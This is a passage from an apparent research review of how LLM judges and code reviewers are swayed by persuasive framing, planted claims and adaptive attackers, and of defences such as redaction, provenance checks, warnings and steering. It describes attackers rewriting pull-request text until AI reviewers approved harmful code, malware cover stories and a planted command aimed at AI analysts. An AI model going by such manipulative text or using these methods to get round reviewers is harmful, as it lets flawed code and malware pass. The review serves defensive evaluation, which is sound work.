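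The formulas assume that suspicion varies equally among true and false cases. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version that lets suspicion vary more among true cases. If it does vary more, moving the threshold can change *d′* even if ability stays the same, which might account for part of the rise in GPT-4o-mini's figure. Asking for a confidence rating instead of a yes or no avoids much of this problem, because an evaluator can then compute hits and false alarms at every threshold.

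False alarms can also reveal a shift in judgment that doesn't show up in hits. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five LLM judges check an assistant's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Whenever a recommendation was wrong, one of the reviews exposed the error. The researchers varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its work. The judges rejected 99.3% of wrong recommendations when the assistant made no claim of checking, and 100% when it made the most elaborate claim.

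The account led the most affected judge to reject more of the correct recommendations, 96% compared with 58%. A test with only wrong recommendations would have missed this harm. The effect was concentrated in three open-weight models (MiniMax M2.5, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next 80B), while Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 barely changed. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described removed much of the problem, because the judges often couldn't tell which reviews were about the recommended restaurant.

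The same arithmetic changes the comparison between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. If a hit means following the trustworthy source and a false alarm means following the unsupported user, *d′* is about 0.2 for Opus and 1.3 for Sonnet. Opus resisted more, but Sonnet was much better at distinguishing the trustworthy source from the unsupported user. This conclusion holds only if the source was as reliable as the prompt said.

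### The answer depends on how the evaluator asks

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) measured how single sentences change a model's stated probability. For example, wet ground suggests rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The study used up to 240 situations, each with one sentence that strengthened a conclusion and one that weakened it. In all 15 set-ups, the models' stated probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points.

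Jhang then asked for five weighted estimates instead of one. The table shows how often the models gave extreme answers (5% or below, or 95% or above) and how far they moved in the right direction.

| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate (%) | Extreme answers, five estimates (%) | Movement, one estimate (points) | Movement, five estimates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6 | 4.3 | 18.6 | 10.7 |
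| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0 | 4.9 | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2 | 14.4 | 25.3 | 22.8 |

Each format has a weakness as a test of manipulation. A model that starts at 100% can't go higher, so a single estimate may hide the effect of a seller's praise. Asking for five estimates leaves more room for change, but it made the two small models respond much less to good evidence. OLMo-2-7B also moved in the wrong direction after about 40% of the sentences, compared with about 16% when it gave one estimate. If this format reduced manipulation, an evaluator would have to check whether it had only made the model less responsive to everything.

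Presenting the same sentence as something that "someone said" reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 set-ups. Discounting hearsay is sensible, but in several models the change also increased the share of moves in the wrong direction, from 16% to 22% in OLMo-2-7B. Such moves are rarely justified, because an anonymous report of a fact is seldom evidence against it. The study can't show whether the discounts were the right size, because its data give only the direction in which each sentence should move the answer.

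### Calibration after persuasion and rewording

A judge that is well calibrated at the start of a conversation may be badly calibrated by the end. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculated the expected calibration error separately for each turn. The researchers asked models factual questions and replied to their answers with a persuasive message. On one set of trivia questions, the error for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6.4% to 26.4%, and on two other sets it rose by 10 and 14 percentage points. It also rose for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B.

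The researchers measured confidence from the probabilities that the model assigned to its words. In 23.7% of the conversations where Llama's confidence rose, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. A system that accepts a verdict whenever confidence is high would have accepted many of these wrong answers.

Harmless rewording is a gentler test, and confidence scores mostly pass it. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, examined ten ways of measuring confidence on 11 models, including GPT-4o. The scores changed little when the researchers reworded the instructions, or when an answer was reworded without changing its meaning. But they also changed little when the answer meant something else. On one set of science questions, the confidence that models stated in words scored 1.00 for stability across equivalent answers but 0.03 for sensitivity to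 answers with different meanings. A perfect measure would score 1 on both.

The usual scores can look good even when a judge ignores the answer it is judging. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues built a confidence measure that was based on how hard each question was and ignored the answer. It had almost no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.17, yet it could not distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

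### Where recent models stand

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested how well models know when they are wrong, without any adversary. Fifteen models and one human volunteer answered 200 private questions with four options each, and stated how confident they were. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Guessing at random with 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

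| | Brier score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 0.117 | 76.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random guesser, although all five answered more than half the questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about equally accurate, but Gemini was much more overconfident. The volunteer had internet access and one minute per question, so matching the volunteer's score is a modest achievement. Newer models have since replaced the best ones tested.

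A good average can also hide poor calibration on hard cases. The 11 older models that Michael and colleagues tested stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. An attacker who can choose which cases to contest will probably choose the hard ones.

Even this much information is missing for most models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed developers' reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the reports included calibration, although most of their benchmarks could measure it with only a confidence score added to each answer.

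### What an evaluation should report

None of these benchmarks covers everything a buyer of an AI judge needs to know, but five results, all measured on the same cases, would cover most of it.

- **Flip rate.** The report should place it beside the rate for identical reruns and harmless paraphrases. FRAGILE supplies a paraphrase baseline. PARROT and CoPE-Bench count how often a model adopts a wrong answer that someone suggests.
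- **Signed shift.** This is the average change in stated probability towards the manipulator's goal. PARROT tracks confidence in both the right answer and the suggested one, and *Hearsay or Fact?* measures shifts caused by honest evidence.
- **Abstention.** Evaluators should give the share of withheld verdicts in each context. MillStone counts refusals, and MISLEADQA lets a model answer that it has insufficient information. ConfidenceBench reports refusals separately, but its Brier score treats each one as a random guess.
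- **Response to valid evidence.** Shapira and colleagues, CoPE-Bench and MillStone all measure whether a model moves. Only tasks with a known posterior, such as those from Shao and colleagues, show whether it moves by the right amount.
- **Worst case under an adaptive attacker.** The question-and-answer benchmarks above use contexts written in advance, so the best evidence comes from attacks such as BITE and the code-review study. The number of attempts belongs beside the success rate. Claude Code approved 8 of 17 harmful changes at the first attempt, 13 within two revisions and all 17 within four. The evaluator should also rerun each successful text, as Alexopoulos and colleagues did.

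## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Judging a defence requires measuring both how well it blocks manipulation and how the judge treats honest evidence when it is in place, and few studies have measured both. Attacks on code reviewers were far more successful when attackers could rehearse them, but none of the experiments below on redaction, warnings, second readers or steering let an attacker revise the text after encountering the defence.

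### Filters built for prompt injection

Defences against prompt injection target instructions. Some find and delete commands in the material a model reads. Others train the model to treat that material as information and to follow instructions only from its user. A seller's glowing description contains no command to delete, and a model that treats it as information about the product is already behaving as it was trained to. This is why such defences largely failed against the rewritten product articles in FramingBench.

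In the *ALIBI* malware study by Choi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro likewise resisted planted commands but accepted an innocent cover story. *ALIBI* also describes Skynet, a real malicious program from 2025 whose author planted a command aimed at AI analysts. According to Check Point Research, the command failed because models recognised and refused it.

A filter could look for persuasive language instead, but honest sellers write persuasively too. Suppose 5% of listings are manipulative, and a filter catches 80% of those but flags 30% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 listings, it flags 40 manipulative and 285 honest ones, so about seven in eight flagged listings are honest.

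### Removing the text

If the manipulation is in the text around a case, an organisation can hide that text from the judge. Alexopoulos and colleagues tried this on the pull requests their adaptive attacker had got approved. They removed different combinations of the description, the commit message (a programmer's short note about a change) and the comments in the code. The table shows how many harmful changes each reviewer still let through, counting three unclear verdicts in the second row as approvals.

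| Text removed | Claude Code (of 17) | CodeRabbit (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 15 |
| Description | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
| Description and code comments | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |

The last row matches the results for the same changes with a plain description, so removing all three undid the attack completely. Removing only the description was much less effective, especially for CodeRabbit. In one case, CodeRabbit had searched the code for a function that makes users' text safe to display. The attacker wrote the function's name in a comment, the search found it there, and CodeRabbit dropped its objection even though the program still had the fault.

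Redaction returns a reviewer to its unaided performance, which isn't perfect. When the researchers resubmitted plain versions that the reviewers had rejected, Claude Code approved 7 of 160 and CodeRabbit 11 of 130. Each tool's approvals came from only two changes, so an attacker who found such a change could keep resubmitting it. An attacker could also move the argument into text that redaction doesn't remove, such as variable names. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite work by Moon and colleagues in which such names affected how LLM judges scored code.

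Nobody knows how much redaction hurts honest programmers, because the study included only harmful changes. A reviewer that can't see the description may reject a correct change, such as one that deletes a safety check because the project now makes that check elsewhere. Redaction can also remove a useful clue. The harmful change that Claude Code had rejected only because its description was false got through again once the description was removed. A project could keep this clue by running the review twice, with and without the description, and having a person check any change that gets two different verdicts.

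Redaction is impossible when the text itself must be judged. A grader can delete a plea from a maths solution, and a fact-checker can hide an author's nationality. But a court can't decide a case without the arguments, and a purchasing assistant would know almost nothing about a pump without the maker's trial results.

### Checking claims against a record

When a claim can't be removed, the system can check where it came from. Choi and colleagues propose checking before the language model reads a suspicious program. Ordinary software would verify the program's digital signature, compare the company named in the text with the one on the signing certificate, and compare the file's size and version with known releases. It would then mark each claim as verified, unverified or contradicted, so that the model could reason about facts and claims separately.

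Unlike most defences, this one could make a judge both harder to fool and more responsive to good evidence. In the earlier inspection example, a "passed inspection" label had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 when half of all makers wrote it themselves. If the marketplace confirms which labels came from the inspector, the ratio for a confirmed label returns to 3, and the judge can safely give it more weight.

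Choi and colleagues did not measure how well these checks work. The checks also depend on records that may not exist. A small developer may not sign its programs, so a judge that treated "unverified" as "false" would penalise honest newcomers. Checking each claim also does not prevent selective reporting. It would confirm that the pump passed four trials without revealing the other six, unless the marketplace also required makers to register every trial before running it.

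### Warning the model

Adding a warning to the judge's instructions takes far fewer resources. Shahriar and colleagues tested two warnings against the pull requests that combined a respected author's name, a remark about false alarms and a list of passed checks. The weaker warning was an instruction to ignore the information around the code. The stronger one listed the places where such information appears and added that the person submitting the code might have written it. The table gives the percentage of previously detected vulnerabilities that each model then passed as safe.

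| Model | No warning | Weaker warning | Stronger warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.9 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.2 | 87.0 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 88.7 | 87.0 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 49.3 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 74.7 | 64.3 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1 | 17.6 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.5 | 27.1 | 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.8 | 20.9 | 24.6 |

The stronger warning worked well for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the five open models still missed at least 39% of the vulnerabilities they had found before. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with either warning. An organisation therefore needs to test a warning on the model it uses.

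Even for the two good results, we don't know whether the warnings increased false alarms, because Shahriar and colleagues tested them only on vulnerable functions. A model that flagged nearly every function would have scored well on that test. In their main experiment, the cues moved detections and false alarms in the same direction, and a warning might do the same.

The malware study has the same gap. Choi and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro in its prompt that whoever writes a file controls its text, and that any claim a file makes about itself needs verification. Of 35 malicious programs, the number Gemini called benign fell from 29 to 15, and the number it rated anything below malicious fell from 31 to 22. No program got a milder verdict because of the prompt. But every program tested was malware. Real security software also describes itself as security software, so the prompt could make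 Gemini wrongly suspicious of it.

Attackers could probably adapt to this prompt. Choi and colleagues had already rewritten an early version of their cover story because cautious models noticed that it contained excuses for particular functions. The later version explained the program's behaviour in the style of release notes.

Wang and colleagues did measure the downside of a warning. Their *MISLEADQA* questions came with true statements about the wrong time, place or entity. They gave six open models a new instruction to answer only from statements that applied to the question, not to correct those statements from their own knowledge, and to abstain if no statement applied or the statements conflicted. The table shows average results on questions the models had answered correctly without any statement.

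| Response to an out-of-scope statement | Original prompt (%) | With the instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 56.8 | 7.0 |
| Wrong answer suggested by the statement | 29.3 | 15.1 |
| Abstained | 12.2 | 77.9 |

The instruction halved the number of wrong answers but also removed almost all the correct ones. Part of that loss was intended, since the instruction told the models not to use what they knew. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how bad a mistake is, so a doctor might accept it but someone shopping for headphones probably wouldn't. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*k*, the instruction raises the total score only when *k* is above about 3.1.

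The instruction also reduced the models' accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% when they were given only the correct statement. Under the instruction, the models should have abstained when a false statement contradicted the correct one, but they did so only 44.5% of the time.

### Adding a second reader

In Wan and colleagues' Deceptive Intent Shielding, a separate analyst model reads each piece of evidence before the judge sees it, explains how it might change people's belief in a claim, and writes a warning that goes in front of it. The table shows how the warnings affected four judges' average belief in the hardest false claims in *MisBelief*, on a scale from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The last three columns show the results with warnings from different analysts.

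| Judge | No evidence | Fabricated evidence | Warned by GPT-4.1 | Warned by GPT-5 | Warned by Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.91 | 2.81 | 3.37 | 3.51 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 4.07 | 3.00 | 3.49 | 3.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 3.85 | 2.99 | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning | 2.03 | 4.05 | 2.71 | 3.36 | 3.45 |

Every analyst reduced belief, but only GPT-4.1's warnings brought the averages down to the midpoint or below. GPT-4.1 had also written the fabricated evidence, and Wan and colleagues suggest that a model may be especially good at spotting patterns like its own. A defender usually doesn't know which model an attacker used.

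It is unclear whether the analysts detected deception. They were told to give a warning whenever the evidence implied that the claim was true, which honest evidence also does. To show that the method was feasible, Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the fabricated evidence, and it labelled about 99% as directly or indirectly supporting the claim. This shows that GPT-5 can recognise when evidence supports a claim, which is much easier than recognising when evidence is deceptive.

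If an analyst put the same warning on all supporting evidence, honest or not, the warning would have a likelihood ratio of 1. A judge that lowered its belief because of it would make the same kind of mistake as one swayed by praise that every seller writes. Some warnings are informative, though. In the paper's example, the claim is that a portrait shows Bonnie Prince Charlie disguised as a woman, and the analyst warns that no credible scholarship supports this. This is ordinary fact-checking, which works only when the analyst knows the subject. All the claims in the experiment were false, so it can't show how much the same warnings would reduce belief in true claims with genuine evidence.

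An organisation can also have several models review each change. Suppose each of three reviewers wrongly approves a harmful change 30% of the time, and the change needs all three approvals. If their errors are independent, it gets through only 2.7% of the time. If the same argument misleads all three on the same occasions, it still gets through 30% of the time. Requiring three approvals also blocks more honest changes. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of them, together they block about 27%.

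The experiments on code review suggest that models share some biases but not others. Framing pushed all eight models that Shahriar and colleagues tested in the same direction, so a panel of them would not cancel that effect. An author's name pushed some models one way and some the other, so a mixed panel might partly cancel it.

Several copies of one model offer less protection. The adaptive attacker eventually fooled all of VulTrial's debating copies of GPT-4o. A panel of different models should be harder to fool, because answers that BITE tuned to one judge often did not score well with another. That advantage shrinks if the attacker can practise against the whole panel.

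### Changing the model

Developers can also try to make the model less sensitive to presentation. Hwang, Kim and colleagues, who built the FRAGILE benchmark, also built VALIGN, a method that adjusts a model while it runs, without retraining it. VALIGN first instructs the model to set aside urgency, vividness and emotional pull and to judge by core values. As the model reads a case, VALIGN adds a direction to its internal activity, taken from the model's activity when the researchers asked what values guide its decisions. It then removes four directions that capture how the activity changes when a case is retold with a different time frame or more vivid language.

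If *h* is the model's activity, *w* the value direction, α the strength of the push and *v*₁ to *v*₄ the directions to remove, the result is

*h*′ = *h*\* − Σ (*h*\* · *v*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ, where *h*\* = *h* + α*w*.

In two dimensions, for example, removing the second direction from an activity of (3, 4) leaves (3, 0). This erases everything the model had encoded in that direction, including anything useful.

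The table shows the percentage of decisions that flipped under value-tinted narration, which had the largest effect of the three kinds of framing, and the percentage that flipped across all three. The paraphrase baseline is for the original models.

| Model | Value-tinted, original | Value-tinted, VALIGN | Paraphrase baseline | All framings, original | All framings, VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
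| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.9 | 12.8 | 18.0 | 28.6 | 13.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.3 | 31.5 | 21.4 | 21.9 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2 | 32.5 | 21.5 | 32.3 | 21.1 |

VALIGN helped Llama most and Mistral least. Llama with VALIGN changed fewer decisions under deliberate reframing than the original model did under harmless paraphrasing, so the method seems to have made Llama steadier in general. That could be an improvement, or it could mean that the model responds less to relevant information, and flip rates alone can't distinguish the two. The risk is clearest in medical triage. The researchers' analysis linked temporal framing to words such as "immediate", and a model that is less sensitive to such words may also respond less to a patient who really does need urgent care.

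Most of the benefit came from the changes inside the model. In a test on Llama that combined two kinds of framing, VALIGN's instruction alone lowered flip rates by about 4 percentage points, while the full method lowered them by 12 to 18. For comparison, the researchers also tried an instruction to evaluate the options objectively, which raised the overall flip rate to 51–53% in the three models. A model choosing between two options at random would flip half the time, so this instruction may have made the answers erratic rather than more sensitive to framing.

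An organisation that reaches a commercial model only through its provider usually can't alter the model's internal activity. That means it usually can't switch off the attention that irrelevant text attracts, which restored much of the lost accuracy in Kukreja and colleagues' small models. The researchers also knew which text was irrelevant because they had added it, and a defender who knew that could delete the text instead.

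Consistency training makes a lasting change to the model instead. A developer records the model's answer to a plain question, adds a cue that should make no difference, such as a user's guess, and trains the model to give the recorded answer to the altered question too. The training minimises

−log P(recorded answer | question with the cue),

so nobody has to supply the right answer. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in Google DeepMind's *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this with a version that matches the model's internal activity instead of its answers. Both versions made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to irrelevant cues, and they reduced sycophancy about equally well.

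This method directly targets the error of updating on text whose likelihood ratio is 1. But if the model's plain answer is wrong, the training teaches it to keep that answer under pressure. Developers also have to choose cues that are irrelevant, because a model trained to ignore every remark about an inspection would ignore the independent inspector too. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* reports this kind of problem with other methods of reducing deference. A developer could guard against it by including cases where the added text is good evidence and training the model to change its answer by the right amount.

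Selected evidence is harder to fit into this scheme because the right probability was about 62% given the pump maker's report and about 2% given the full record. Training a judge to answer 2% in both cases would teach it to reject any pump whose maker shows four successes, including the durable ones.
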